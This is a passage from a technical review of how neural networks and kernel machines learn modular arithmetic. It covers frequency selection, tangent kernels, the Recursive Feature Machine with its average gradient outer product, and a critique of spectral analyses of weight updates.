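Even when each unit settles on a single frequency, the network as a whole is not limited to a few key frequencies. When He and colleagues trained 512 units on the full table modulo 23, the units covered all 11 frequencies. This is expected if each unit picks its frequency independently, because the chance that all 512 miss a given frequency is then less than one in 10²⁰. Dropping frequencies would not help this network either. With 128 idealized units of fixed size, the loss was 1.64 when they all shared one frequency and about 10⁻¹⁴ when they used all 11.

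Networks that keep few frequencies usually have an embedding matrix, which all the hidden units share. Ding, Guo and colleagues studied such a network in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), using addition modulo 59 and embedding vectors of length 128. They defined the signal of a frequency as the squared size of the embedding's Fourier transform at that frequency. All 29 frequencies start with similar signals, and typically three to five survive.

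To test whether a frequency's starting signal affects its survival, they trained 50 networks from each of ten initial embeddings, redrawing the other weights and the training pairs each time. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. When they raised an arbitrary frequency's signal well above the others before training, it survived almost every time, and when they lowered it well below the average, it rarely did.

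Fewer frequencies survived under stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network did not generalize. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding was negligible after about 1,000 of 30,000 steps, so weight decay was the main influence on the signals from then on.

The correlation of 0.85 is for survival rates averaged over 50 runs, so it doesn't show how well survival can be predicted in a single run. To predict individual outcomes, Ding and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the starting signal and its growth at step 4, and it was right 83.8 percent of the time. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always guessing that a frequency dies is right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore little evidence that it can predict survival, unless the data contained similar numbers of frequencies that survived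 and died.

A frequency's starting signal doesn't fully determine whether it survives. When all but one or two randomly chosen frequencies were set to zero in the starting embedding, the network had trouble learning the task, other frequencies reappeared, and it ended up with at least three. When the two frequencies kept were instead the ones that had come out strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding, the network learned the task well with just those two.

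### What the training data contribute

He and colleagues start their equations from waves, while Wang and colleagues derive the waves from statistics of the training data. For a fixed first number a, they tabulate how often each second number b occurs with each answer. On the full addition table, this gives a matrix that shifts a list of p numbers by a places. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors, which are the waves. When the starting weights are small, the main part of the gradient splits into a separate piece for each wave.

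The method also works for other operations. For bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the statistics lead to the Hadamard basis, whose members take only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. The weights of a network trained on XOR developed these patterns.

These statistics determine that the features will be waves, but on the full table they give every frequency the same growth constant, so the starting weights determine which frequency dominates. Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations by simulating them alongside an actual network modulo 7 with 50 hidden units, using the same starting weights for both. About half of the units settled on a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations gave the same frequency for 93 percent of those. There are three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

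That check used the full table. When some pairs are missing, the gradient contains a random error that mixes the frequencies. Wang and colleagues prove that this error averages to zero over random training sets, and they bound its variance. For squaring units with independent random weights, a rough calculation gives an error in the first gradient of the input weights that is 0.7 times the regular part if training covers 80 percent of the table, and 1.4 times if it covers half. Once a unit's weights follow a single aligned wave at p = 29, the regular part is almost four times stronger relative to the error. The choice of training pairs should therefore matter most at the start, when the frequencies are nearly tied. Nobody seems to have measured how often that choice changes which frequency dominates.

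The order in which the frequencies are learned is predictable in one setting. Kunin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the inputs are shifted copies of a fixed pattern, a squaring network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. The estimated wait before a frequency is learned scales with the inverse cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong takes eight times as long, other things being equal. In their run with strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the network learned the frequencies in this order. The theory doesn't predict an order for one-hot inputs.

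### What the untrained kernel could show

In Kunin and colleagues' example, the kernel would correctly predict the order in which the network learns the three frequencies. The earlier calculation for one-hot inputs carries over and gives the sum modes eigenvalues proportional to the fourth power of the strengths. From the first frequency learned to the last, these are in the ratio 256 : 16 : 1. However, a Fourier transform of the pattern would show the same order directly.

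With one-hot inputs and an embedding, the starting signals are present in the kernel but hard to see in its eigenfunctions. The layerwise kernel of the weights that read the embedding is roughly the inner product of the embedding vectors. For a wave v in a with norm 1, vᵀKv, averaged over the cosine and the sine, is proportional to the signal that Ding and colleagues measured. In an embedding like theirs, these signals differ from their average by only about 9 percent, while the eigenvalues of the inner-product matrix range from about 0.1 to 2.8 times their average because the vectors are random. The top eigenvectors are therefore arbitrary mixtures of all frequencies. A frequency would have to grow well beyond this random spread before it appeared as a leading eigenfunction, and a Fourier transform of the embedding would show it much sooner.

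Phase alignment is even harder to detect from the initial kernel. In a quadratic network, reversing the sign of one unit's output weights changes D by 180 degrees at every frequency, which turns the best possible alignment into the worst. The kernel stays the same, as it does when every weight in W₂ changes sign, so no method that uses the untrained kernel alone can distinguish the two cases. A method that uses the kernel from a few training steps later could, because the aligned frequencies will have grown and the misaligned ones will have shrunk.

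An untrained kernel on the full grid does not depend on which pairs are later used for training. A prediction that accounts for the training pairs has to use the kernel on those pairs, together with their labels.

### A test of the kernel as a predictor

No published work appears to have tested whether the tangent kernel predicts key frequencies. The closest result is a curve in Lin's paper, for a transformer with key frequencies 1 and 12, that shows the overlap between the top five eigenvectors of the unembedding kernel and the sum modes at those frequencies. The overlap rises smoothly, and fastest around epoch 200, when the network begins to generalize. But Lin took the two frequencies from the end of the run. A real prediction would use the kernel to distinguish them from the other 12 before the outcome was known.

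A suitable experiment would use many copies of that small transformer, each with its own starting weights and training pairs:

1. Save the weights at the start and at several fixed points early in training.
2. At each point, compute vᵀKv for the cosine and sine of every frequency, for the a and b modes and for the sum modes, and rank the 14 frequencies by the result.
3. At the end, find the key frequencies without the kernel, by deleting each frequency from the logits as Nanda and colleagues did.
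4. Calculate how often a key frequency had ranked above one that the network dropped.

Guessing would give 50 percent. With two key frequencies per network, 100 networks would be enough to estimate the figure to within about 2 percentage points. For the hidden activity, step 2 amounts to splitting Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's measure, the share of activity in the sum modes, into one share per frequency.

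A stricter test would take the Fourier transform of the leading eigenvectors and check whether it peaks at the eventual key frequencies. For the reasons above, this test should fail at the start of training, and running it during training would show when it begins to work.

Training repeatedly from the same starting weights, with newly drawn training pairs each time, would show how much of the outcome can be predicted from those weights. If the key frequencies change from run to run, nothing computed from the starting weights alone can predict them reliably. The optimizer should stay the same throughout, since Sager and colleagues found that it affects how many units remain in use.

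The kernel would also have to predict the surviving frequencies better than the embedding's Fourier transform does at the same step. This would be harder later in training, when the weights are more informative. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.4 percent of answers right. Idealized networks built from the phases in the trained networks' weights got 95.8 percent right. The same procedure also gave substantial accuracy for networks that had fitted their training data but not yet begun to generalize. Most of the circuit may therefore be readable from the weights by the start of the plateau, so the kernel would have to identify the key frequencies while the network is still memorizing.

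## A kernel machine that learns the Fourier features

The lower bound applies to networks that keep their initial kernel. A kernel machine that updates its kernel using the labels can still learn modular addition, and its test accuracy jumps late, as a network's does. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues showed this in *Emergence in non-neural models* with the Recursive Feature Machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues had introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The algorithm uses neither hidden units nor gradient descent.

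### Fit, measure, reweight

The kernel contains a matrix M with one row and one column for each of the 2p input coordinates. Mallinar and colleagues used a quadratic and a Gaussian version:

k(x, x′; M) = (xᵀMx′)²

k(x, x′; M) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/2.5)

M starts as the identity matrix. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Fit every output by kernel regression, f_c(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i; M), with coefficients α_i that reproduce all the training labels exactly.
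2. Compute the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, from the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input: G = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_c ∇f_c(x_i) ∇f_c(x_i)ᵀ.
3. Replace M with the matrix square root of G.

The inputs are one-hot, but f_c is defined for any real numbers, so the gradients exist. A diagonal entry of G is large if the outputs are sensitive to that coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is large if two coordinates tend to affect the outputs in the same way. The new M stretches the input space along the directions to which the current fit is most sensitive.

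### Two iterations by hand

Suppose p = 3 and the kernel is quadratic. The training set is the six pairs with a ≠ b, and the held-out pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). When M is the identity, the kernel is 4 between a pair and itself, 1 between two pairs that share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, this is the average initial tangent kernel of W₁ in the quadratic network, so the first fit is the fixed-kernel regression discussed earlier.

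For output c, the two training pairs with sum c get the coefficient 5/18, and the other four get −1/18. At (0, 1), for example, output 1 equals 4 · 5/18 − 1/18 − 1/18 = 1, as required. At the held-out pair (0, 0), the correct answer 0 scores −0.22 and the two wrong answers score 0.44 each.

Now compute the gradients. At (0, 1), the gradient of output 1 has the value 1 at the coordinates a = 0 and b = 1, −1/9 at a = 2 and b = 2, and zero at the others. Multiplying such gradients together, summing over the outputs and averaging over the six pairs gives G. Its block linking the coordinates of a to those of b is

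| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| a = 1 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| a = 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

The entries depend only on b − a modulo 3, so they are constant along each diagonal, including diagonals that wrap around the edge. Such a matrix is called circulant.

The square root of G also has a circulant block. In the second iteration, the kernel between (0, 0) and (1, 2), which have the same sum, rises from zero to only 0.006. After the second fit, the correct answer for (0, 0) scores −0.18 and the wrong ones 0.35, so the predictions are still wrong even though the features have changed. The training set in this example is also too symmetric, a problem that later experiments examined at larger p.

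### The late jump

Mallinar and colleagues ran the quadratic version for 30 iterations on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division at p = 61. Training error was zero from the first iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss barely changed for about eight iterations, then accuracy rose sharply to 100 percent. The loss on the correct answer's output followed the same curve, so the flat test loss was not an artifact of averaging over 61 outputs. The Gaussian version also learned all four tasks.

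In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) replicated these results with both kernels on random halves of the table. In separate runs with the Gaussian kernel at p = 97, accuracy after 30 iterations rose fairly sharply once the training set covered about 25 percent of the table, while test loss fell gradually as the training set grew.

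After training on addition, the matrix M has two equal diagonal blocks, each a multiple of the identity plus a constant, and a circulant block linking a to b. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only after reordering the nonzero numbers by the powers of a generator.

### Why a circulant block helps

Let the block have entries g(b − a). Applying it to a wave in b gives

Σ_b g(b − a) cos(ωb) = Σ_d g(d) cos(ωa + ωd) = R cos(ωa + θ),

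where R and θ depend on g and ω but not on a. The block changes a wave's size and phase and leaves its frequency alone. In complex notation, where a phase shift is just multiplication by a number, the Fourier modes are its eigenvectors. This holds for every circulant matrix, whatever the values of g.

In the quadratic kernel, the block groups pairs by their sum. For inputs (a, b) and (a′, b′), the block contributes g(b′ − a) + g(b − a′) to xᵀMx′. The two arguments are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. If the values of g are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the square of this contribution averages 4 for pairs with equal sums and 2 for all others. The prediction for a held-out pair can therefore use training pairs that have the same sum, even if they share neither of its numbers.

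This explains why the particular values of g matter little. Mallinar and colleagues built a matrix with a random circulant block, transformed the inputs with it, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine at p = 61. It outperformed the Recursive Feature Machine, which had to learn such a block. The random block gives a fixed kernel that generalizes, but this does not contradict the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues, because most relabelings of the numbers destroy the circulant pattern. By choosing a circulant block, the experimenter supplies the order of the numbers, which the machine would otherwise have to learn from the labels.

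Imposing circulant structure helped in two other experiments. At p = 97, replacing the learned block with an exactly circulant one at each iteration made test accuracy rise sooner. Quadratic networks trained on 17.5 percent of the table reached full test accuracy within several hundred epochs when their inputs had passed through a random circulant transformation, but did not reach it within 3,000 epochs with ordinary one-hot inputs.

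A random g contains all frequencies, and the learned matrices are not low-rank either. In principle, a model could solve the task with one frequency by placing a and b on a circle, multiplying them as complex numbers and picking the nearest answer. The resulting AGOP would have rank 4, but neither the kernel machine nor the quadratic networks learned this solution.

### The link to the Fourier multiplication algorithm

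Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine with a suitable block-circulant matrix implements the Fourier multiplication algorithm. This algorithm is the mechanism of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, but with every frequency included at equal strength. The theorem assumes block-circulant features and does not prove that the Recursive Feature Machine learns them, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes it as such a proof. The theorem also uses a different matrix for each answer and applies to a machine trained on the complete table.

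The last assumption matters most. The matrices in the theorem only permute the p² one-hot inputs among themselves. Since all of them are in the training set, regression with the identity matrix gives exactly the same predictor, so the theorem cannot show that circulant features help with missing pairs. The equivalence is also exact only on one-hot pairs. Writing u and v for the two halves of a general input, the proof omits a remainder,

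(|u|² + |v|²)/(2p + 2) − (Σu)(Σv)/(p + 1),

which vanishes for one-hot pairs and is small for large p.

A calculation in the opposite direction is more informative. Suppose that a predictor already computes the algorithm exactly, f_c = Σ_a u_a v_{c−a}. At a training pair (a′, b′), the gradient of f_c is 1 at coordinate c − b′ of the first half and at coordinate c − a′ of the second. The difference between these coordinates is b′ − a′ for every c, so summing over the answers fills one whole diagonal of the block. The AGOP therefore has identity matrices as its diagonal blocks, and a circulant block with

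g(d) = (number of training pairs with b − a = d)/n.

This reproduces the form of the learned matrix and suggests where g comes from. A random training set has more pairs on some diagonals than on others. With half the table at p = 61, the number of pairs per diagonal typically varies by about 13 percent. This pattern is faint compared with the identity blocks, so the iterations would have to amplify it. On the complete table, every diagonal has the same number of pairs and the block is constant, even though the predictor gets every sum right.

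### Training sets that are too regular

Tomàs and colleagues found that the training set needs to be uneven. When they trained on every pair modulo 61 except those with a = b, which is 98 percent of the table, test accuracy was 0 percent. Moving a single random training pair to the test set raised the Gaussian version's accuracy to 98 percent. The quadratic version needed more moves, reaching 62 percent after 100 and 91 percent after 200. Moving each pair together with its mirror image, (a, b) with (b, a), did not help either version.

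The formula for g explains the failure. With only the diagonal a = b missing, g has one value at d = 0 and another everywhere else. The kernel can match (a, b) to its mirror image (b, a), but not to other pairs with the same sum. A held-out pair (a, a) is its own mirror image, so matching mirror images doesn't help with it. The feature matrices that Tomàs and colleagues plotted have the same structure, with strong entries only in the positions expected from the identity and the swap.

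They then started the Gaussian version from such a matrix and trained it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It correctly classified exactly the held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. However, starting from a matrix that encoded a different reflection restored full accuracy on the original symmetric split, so symmetry in the data does not always prevent the model from generalizing.

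### Input gradients and parameter gradients

The AGOP and the tangent kernel are both built from products of gradients, but they describe different things.

| | Tangent kernel | AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients with respect to | weights | inputs |
| Each entry compares | two inputs | two input coordinates |
| Size on the full grid at p = 29 | 841 × 841 | 58 × 58 |
| An eigenvector gives | any function of the pair | g(a) + h(b) |
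| Sum modes as eigenvectors | possible | impossible |

The last row follows from the one above it. An AGOP eigenvector has one entry for each input coordinate, so it can only add a number assigned to a and a number assigned to b. Sum modes are orthogonal to all such functions, so the ones Lin found in the tangent kernel cannot be AGOP eigenvectors. They can appear in the reweighted kernel k(x, x′; M), because it compares whole pairs (a, b).

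The AGOP can still distinguish addition from subtraction, unlike the average tangent kernel of the quadratic network. Repeating the calculation above for subtraction gives a block constant along the other diagonals, where a + b is fixed. But this difference depends on an uneven training set and disappears on the complete table.

For a network, the tangent kernel and the AGOP both depend on q(x), the gradient of an output with respect to the values entering the hidden units. The layerwise tangent kernel of W₁ is (x · x′)(q(x) · q(x′)). Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, write the AGOP as W₁ᵀQW₁, where Q is the average of q(x)q(x)ᵀ over the data. The tangent kernel compares these gradients between inputs, while the AGOP averages their outer products over inputs and uses W₁ to map the result back to input coordinates.

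Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that WᵀW in a trained layer is approximately proportional to a power of the AGOP, a relation called the neural feature ansatz. Mallinar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between W₁ᵀW₁ and the square root of the AGOP in quadratic networks trained on half of the addition table modulo 61. Both matrices had circulant blocks, so the kernel machine and the networks learned similar input features.

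### Progress before the jump

Since neither loss nor accuracy predicts the jump, Mallinar and colleagues propose two other measures. Circulant deviation is the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the block and the average of its diagonal, divided by the sum of the squared entries. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the one at the end of training. In the kernel machine, both improved gradually, almost linearly at first, while test performance stayed flat.

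Both depend on hindsight, because one requires knowing about circulant matrices and the other requires the finished model. A low circulant deviation does not guarantee generalization. In the example with p = 3, the deviation is exactly zero after one iteration, yet the correct answer still has the lowest score.

Some theory explains how features can improve before predictions do. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that when the target depends on only a few directions in the input, the AGOP of a first fit can identify all of them, even if that fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target. Nobody has proved a comparable result for modular addition, whose learned features are not low-rank.

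Mallinar and colleagues also use the gradual improvement to argue against the lazy-to-rich account of grokking. The kernel machine updates its features from the first iteration, so a late jump does not require a long lazy phase. Kumar and colleagues accept this point. The results rule out any general explanation based on weight norms or a particular optimizer, though those may still determine the delay in networks. The evidence for gradual improvement was more mixed in the networks. AGOP alignment rose early, but for addition and subtraction the circulant deviation improved only after a delay.

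### Other update rules and noisy labels

The AGOP is not the only matrix that works. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the condition that the gradient of the loss, including weight decay of strength λ, is zero at the end of training. For a layer with inputs h_i and loss ℓ_i on example i, this implies

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i (∂ℓ_i/∂h_i) h_iᵀ.

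They used the right-hand side in place of the AGOP to update the kernel machine. Trained on half of the addition table modulo 61, it also reached 100 percent test accuracy after a delay. Its matrix was block-circulant but different from the one the AGOP produced on the same split, which is further evidence that many circulant patterns work. They also constructed a small dataset, unrelated to modular arithmetic, on which the ansatz fails. On this dataset, a trained network's WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with their formula and less than 0.07 with the AGOP.

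The kernel machine is much less robust than a network when the data are imperfect. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) trained both on half of the table modulo 61, with up to 32 percent of the training labels wrong. The networks stayed above 80 percent test accuracy, while the kernel machine finished 68 percentage points lower. Drawing the training pairs with replacement, which repeats some pairs and leaves fewer distinct ones, also greatly reduced the kernel machine's accuracy.

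Pasternak traced the failure under label noise to the features, not the regression. A standard kernel machine was almost perfect at every noise level when it used the hidden activity of a network trained with 16 percent wrong labels. Random circulant features also helped considerably. A modified algorithm transforms the labels with the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting and averages the AGOP over several iterations. It closed an average of 64 percent of the gap on addition and multiplication.

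## Fourier modes read from the weight updates

The tangent kernel and the AGOP both describe a model at one moment of training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for Fourier modes in the weight changes between training steps. In a transformer that had learned addition modulo 97, the effect of the main directions of change varied across the inputs as a wave of frequency 25 or 26. Xu concludes that training selects the circuit's frequencies, but the experiments don't yet establish that the circuit uses these ones.

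### From twenty updates to one frequency

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on half of the table, using AdamW and strong weight decay. They learned to generalize on four tasks, a + b, a − b, ab and a² + b². On two further polynomials they did not, and those runs served as controls. The analysis has four steps:

1. Take 20 successive updates of the attention weights, each a list of 131,072 numbers, and compute the 20 × 20 Gram matrix of their inner products.
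2. Use the entries of each eigenvector of this matrix as coefficients to add up the 20 updates. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v_k in weight space. The directions with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the movement.
3. Shift the weights along v_k by 0.5 percent of their norm. For every pair (a, b), record the change Δh_k(a, b) in the vector of 128 numbers that the last layer produces at the first position, and square its length.
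4. Average these squared lengths over all pairs with the same answer, and take the Fourier transform of the averages. The concentration is the share of the power at the strongest frequency.

Xu uses a baseline of 0.021, the concentration of a flat spectrum with 48 frequencies. This is too low for a fair comparison, because concentration is the strongest frequency's share of the power, and in random noise that share averages about 0.09.

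### Results on four tasks

For addition, Xu reports these values for the first five directions, measured after the network had generalized:

| Direction | Strongest frequency | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.12 |

Noise would almost never produce concentrations of 0.33 or 0.40. But Xu counts the first three directions as the leading ones and describes them as a single mode at a frequency of about 25 to 26. Waves at frequencies 25 and 26 are orthogonal over the 97 answers, so they are two modes. Frequency 26 is also among the three strongest frequencies in directions 4 and 5, so it seems to be a property of the whole network more than of its leading directions.

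The cut after the third direction is partly arbitrary. Xu (2026) applied the method with 10 updates to two-layer transformers of the same width in a companion theory paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics*. At the end of training, the largest drop between neighboring eigenvalues came after the first direction in 9 of 12 runs.

Multiplication gave the clearest support for the method. When Xu grouped the pairs by their product, the three directions had different strongest frequencies and concentrations of at most 0.11. Xu then replaced each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm, its position in the list of powers of 5, which turns multiplication into addition modulo 96. All three directions then peaked at frequency 29, and the concentration of the first rose from 0.054 to 0.32. As a control, Xu applied the logarithm to the addition network, and the concentration fell to between a fifth and a third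 of its previous value.

The low starting value of 0.054 also makes sense, because a single wave in the logarithm contains all 48 ordinary frequencies, and the strongest holds at most 4.2 percent of the power. This also explains why Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 97 used all ordinary frequencies about equally.

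For subtraction, the three directions peaked at frequencies 16, 6 and 32, with an average concentration of about 0.16. Lower-ranked directions had the same average, which Xu reports as a negative result. The problem may be the method, since Furuta and colleagues found only a few strong frequencies in the embedding of a subtraction network, much as for addition.

For a² + b², Xu tried five Fourier bases and found no dominant frequency in any of them. The concentrations, between 0.10 and 0.15, were close to what noise would give. Two of the five bases are actually the same. Since 22² equals −1 modulo 97,

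a² + b² = (a + 22b)(a − 22b),

and adding the logarithms of the two factors gives the logarithm of the output, which Xu had already tried.

Xu then tested whether the network computes a² + b² by combining addition and multiplication, as in (a + b)² − 2ab. Waves from the two simpler tasks explained up to 4 percent of the variance in Δh_k, and including their products raised this to 15 or 16 percent. Xu takes this as evidence of composition specific to a² + b². But the products helped almost as much on tasks that don't need them, raising the explained variance by 9 to 11 percentage points for addition and 10 or 11 for multiplication, compared with about 12 for a² + b².

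Xu also trained one network on addition, multiplication and a² + b² together. For a² + b², the concentration at frequency 26 rose from 0.09 to 0.20, which Xu interprets as reuse of the addition circuit. However, 26 was the frequency of the separate addition network. Showing reuse would require finding the frequency that the joint network uses for addition.

### What squaring does to a frequency

Step 3 squares the change, which can alter its frequency. Suppose that one coordinate of Δh_k is c + A cos(ωs), where s is the sum a + b. Its square is

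c² + ½A² + 2cA cos(ωs) + ½A² cos(2ωs).

If the constant c is zero, all the variation is at twice the original frequency. A peak at 26 would come from a wave at 13, and a peak at 25 from a wave at 36, because 2 × 36 = 72 and frequency 72 is equivalent to 97 − 72 = 25. If the coordinates contain several waves, squaring also produces the sums and differences of their frequencies. If two orthogonal coordinates contain a cosine and a sine of the same frequency and strength, their squares would sum to a constant and produce no peak.

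Another of Xu's measurements largely settles the question for the first addition direction. The first principal component of Δh₁, without squaring, has a concentration of 0.67 at frequency 26, so the original change does contain a wave at that frequency. A large constant part in the original change would explain why the squared version peaks there too.

Doubling also cannot explain the multiplication peak at 29, because doubling a frequency modulo 96 gives an even number. For subtraction, doubling remains possible because 32 is twice 16, so the directions that peaked at 16 and 32 may reflect a single wave.

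### Whose circuit has frequency 25?

Xu writes that the same frequencies appear in the training updates and in the finished circuits, and credits Nanda and colleagues with finding frequency 25 in a network that adds modulo 97. Nanda and colleagues did not study that modulus. Their main network adds modulo 113 and does not use frequency 25, and their additional experiments used moduli 53, 109 and 401. Frequency 25 appears once in their table of additional runs, for a network that adds modulo 109.

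The key frequencies change from seed to seed, so even a different network with the right modulus would be a poor comparison. Xu's paper does not apply Fourier analysis to the weights of the networks whose updates it examines. The claimed match therefore compares one network with another, and only the wave form of the features carries over between them.

The missing test requires only a Fourier transform of the trained embedding. If the addition network had four key frequencies, a randomly chosen frequency would be one of them with probability 1/12, and two randomly chosen frequencies would both be among them with probability about 1/190. Finding both 25 and 26 among the key frequencies would therefore be good evidence for Xu's claim.

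### How updates relate to kernel eigenfunctions

Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of an output with one row per training example and one column per weight. The tangent kernel is then K = JJᵀ. The singular value decomposition of J pairs each kernel eigenfunction u_i, which has eigenvalue λ_i, with a direction w_i in weight space:

Jw_i = √λ_i u_i and Jᵀu_i = √λ_i w_i.

An eigenfunction is therefore the pattern of output changes from moving the weights along w_i, divided by √λ_i. Xu's third step also turns a weight direction into a pattern over inputs, but it uses directions from the weight updates and measures an internal vector rather than the output.

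In plain gradient descent, the update is −ηJᵀr, where r contains the remaining errors. If r = Σ c_i u_i, the update is

−η Σ c_i √λ_i w_i.

A direction's rank in the kernel depends only on its eigenvalue λ_i, but its contribution to the update, √λ_i c_i, also depends on c_i, the error that remains along it. For example, if two eigenfunctions have eigenvalues of 100 and 4 and remaining errors of 0.01 and 1, the first ranks far higher but contributes only 0.1 to the update, while the second contributes 2. Xu derives the same weighting in the theory paper, where each entry of the Gram matrix combines the errors at two steps with a tangent kernel that compares the gradients at those steps.

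This could be an advantage in modular addition. Functions of a alone or b alone make up the first cliff of the quadratic network's kernel, but they contribute nothing to the target on the full table. If the network's output doesn't contain them either, neither does the error, and gradient descent does not move the weights along the corresponding directions. The updates would then show the sum modes without the block that comes from the one-hot inputs.

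Each update mixes all the eigenfunctions that still have some error. If the errors and the kernel hardly change over a 20-step window, the updates are nearly parallel and their Gram matrix has one large eigenvalue, even if five frequencies contribute, so the number of leading directions is not a count of learned features. A researcher can separate two frequencies only if their contributions change differently within the window.

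*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) also suggests caution. It reports experiments on two-layer networks without attention, with 2,048 hidden units, that learned addition modulo 71. With squaring units, two directions came to dominate the updates in all 15 runs with weight decay, typically about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99 percent. Networks with ReLU units also generalized, but the same detector found no such dominance in any of the 15 runs. When the detector used a window of 5 or 10 updates, it gave false alarms in all three control runs without weight decay, but it gave none with a window of 20 or 30.

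### Weight decay in the updates

The formula for the update holds only for plain gradient descent. AdamW averages and rescales the gradients, which changes the direction of the step. Weight decay adds a step toward zero, parallel to the current weights. Since the weights barely change direction in 20 steps, the weight decay steps are nearly parallel to each other and can dominate the leading direction once the errors are small.

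In a follow-up paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) separated the contributions of the gradient and weight decay on two other tasks, tracking the depth of nested brackets and translating commands into actions. Before the networks generalized, the gradient supplied 97.6 percent of the update energy along the leading direction on the bracket task and 88.7 percent on the command task. At the transition, its share dropped to 5.3 and 0.2 percent, respectively, and weight decay supplied the rest. Late in training, the gradient's share had returned to 87 percent on the bracket task but was only 2 percent on the command task. For modular arithmetic, Xu calls the gradient's late share high but gives no number.

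That number would help interpret the Fourier results, because the spectra for all four tasks come from one seed after generalization. Even a direction due entirely to weight decay could produce waves, because moving along it slightly rescales the attention weights. If the attention layers already carry waves, the resulting change will contain them too. The waves would then reflect the finished circuit rather than something training was still adding.

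Showing that training selects these modes requires measurements from before the circuit is complete. Xu gives one measurement from the transition. In the addition network, the first direction peaked at frequency 25 during the transition, at 32.8 times the flat baseline, and at frequency 26 afterward, at about 16 times the baseline.

Weight decay may also explain a result that Xu presents as a paradox. Removing the two leading directions from the bracket network's attention weights lowered its accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no effect. Yet shifting the weights along the leading direction hardly changed the output. Xu concludes that the network depends on how this direction is oriented, but not on small movements along it.

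If the leading direction is nearly parallel to the weights, there may be a simpler explanation. Removing that direction would delete most of the attention weights, whereas a small shift along it would only rescale them. Removing a random direction from the 131,072 dimensions would typically delete less than a thousandth of a percent of the weights' squared norm, so a better control would remove random parts of the weights with the same norm as the part along the leading directions.

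### Do heads and activations miss the structure?

Xu argues that standard interpretability tools cannot detect the structure of the leading directions because it exists only in how the network responds across inputs. Xu offers three tests to support this.

Xu first looked for a direction concentrated in one attention head. The largest block held about 14 percent of a direction's squared norm, which Xu compares with an even share of 12.5 percent for eight heads. But the definition also divides each head into four matrices, which makes 32 blocks. An even share would then be about 3 percent, so the directions would be spread out but far from uniform.

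In the test on activations, the changes Δh_k occupied about 40 effective dimensions out of 128. They were therefore not confined to a few activation directions, but their main direction could still contain a clear wave. Xu's analysis found such a wave, since the concentration of 0.67 comes from the first principal component of the activation changes. The peak in that direction, found with an ordinary activation method, was sharper than that of the squared response, whose concentration after generalization was 0.33.

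Xu also trained a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the leading directions affected the same features. Their overlap was no greater than for random directions. Xu did not test whether the autoencoder's features were periodic, so the result can't show that they miss the Fourier structure.

Other researchers have found that structure directly in heads and activations. Nanda and colleagues plotted an attention head that varied at frequency 35 and a neuron that varied at frequency 42. They also trained five two-layer transformers, which are closer to Xu's networks, and found three to five key frequencies in each. When they projected the neurons' activity onto the output directions for those frequencies, single waves in a + b explained an average of 72 to 95 percent of the variance, depending on the network. Standard tools can detect the waves, although Xu's tests suggest that an update direction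 involves many heads and activation dimensions at once.
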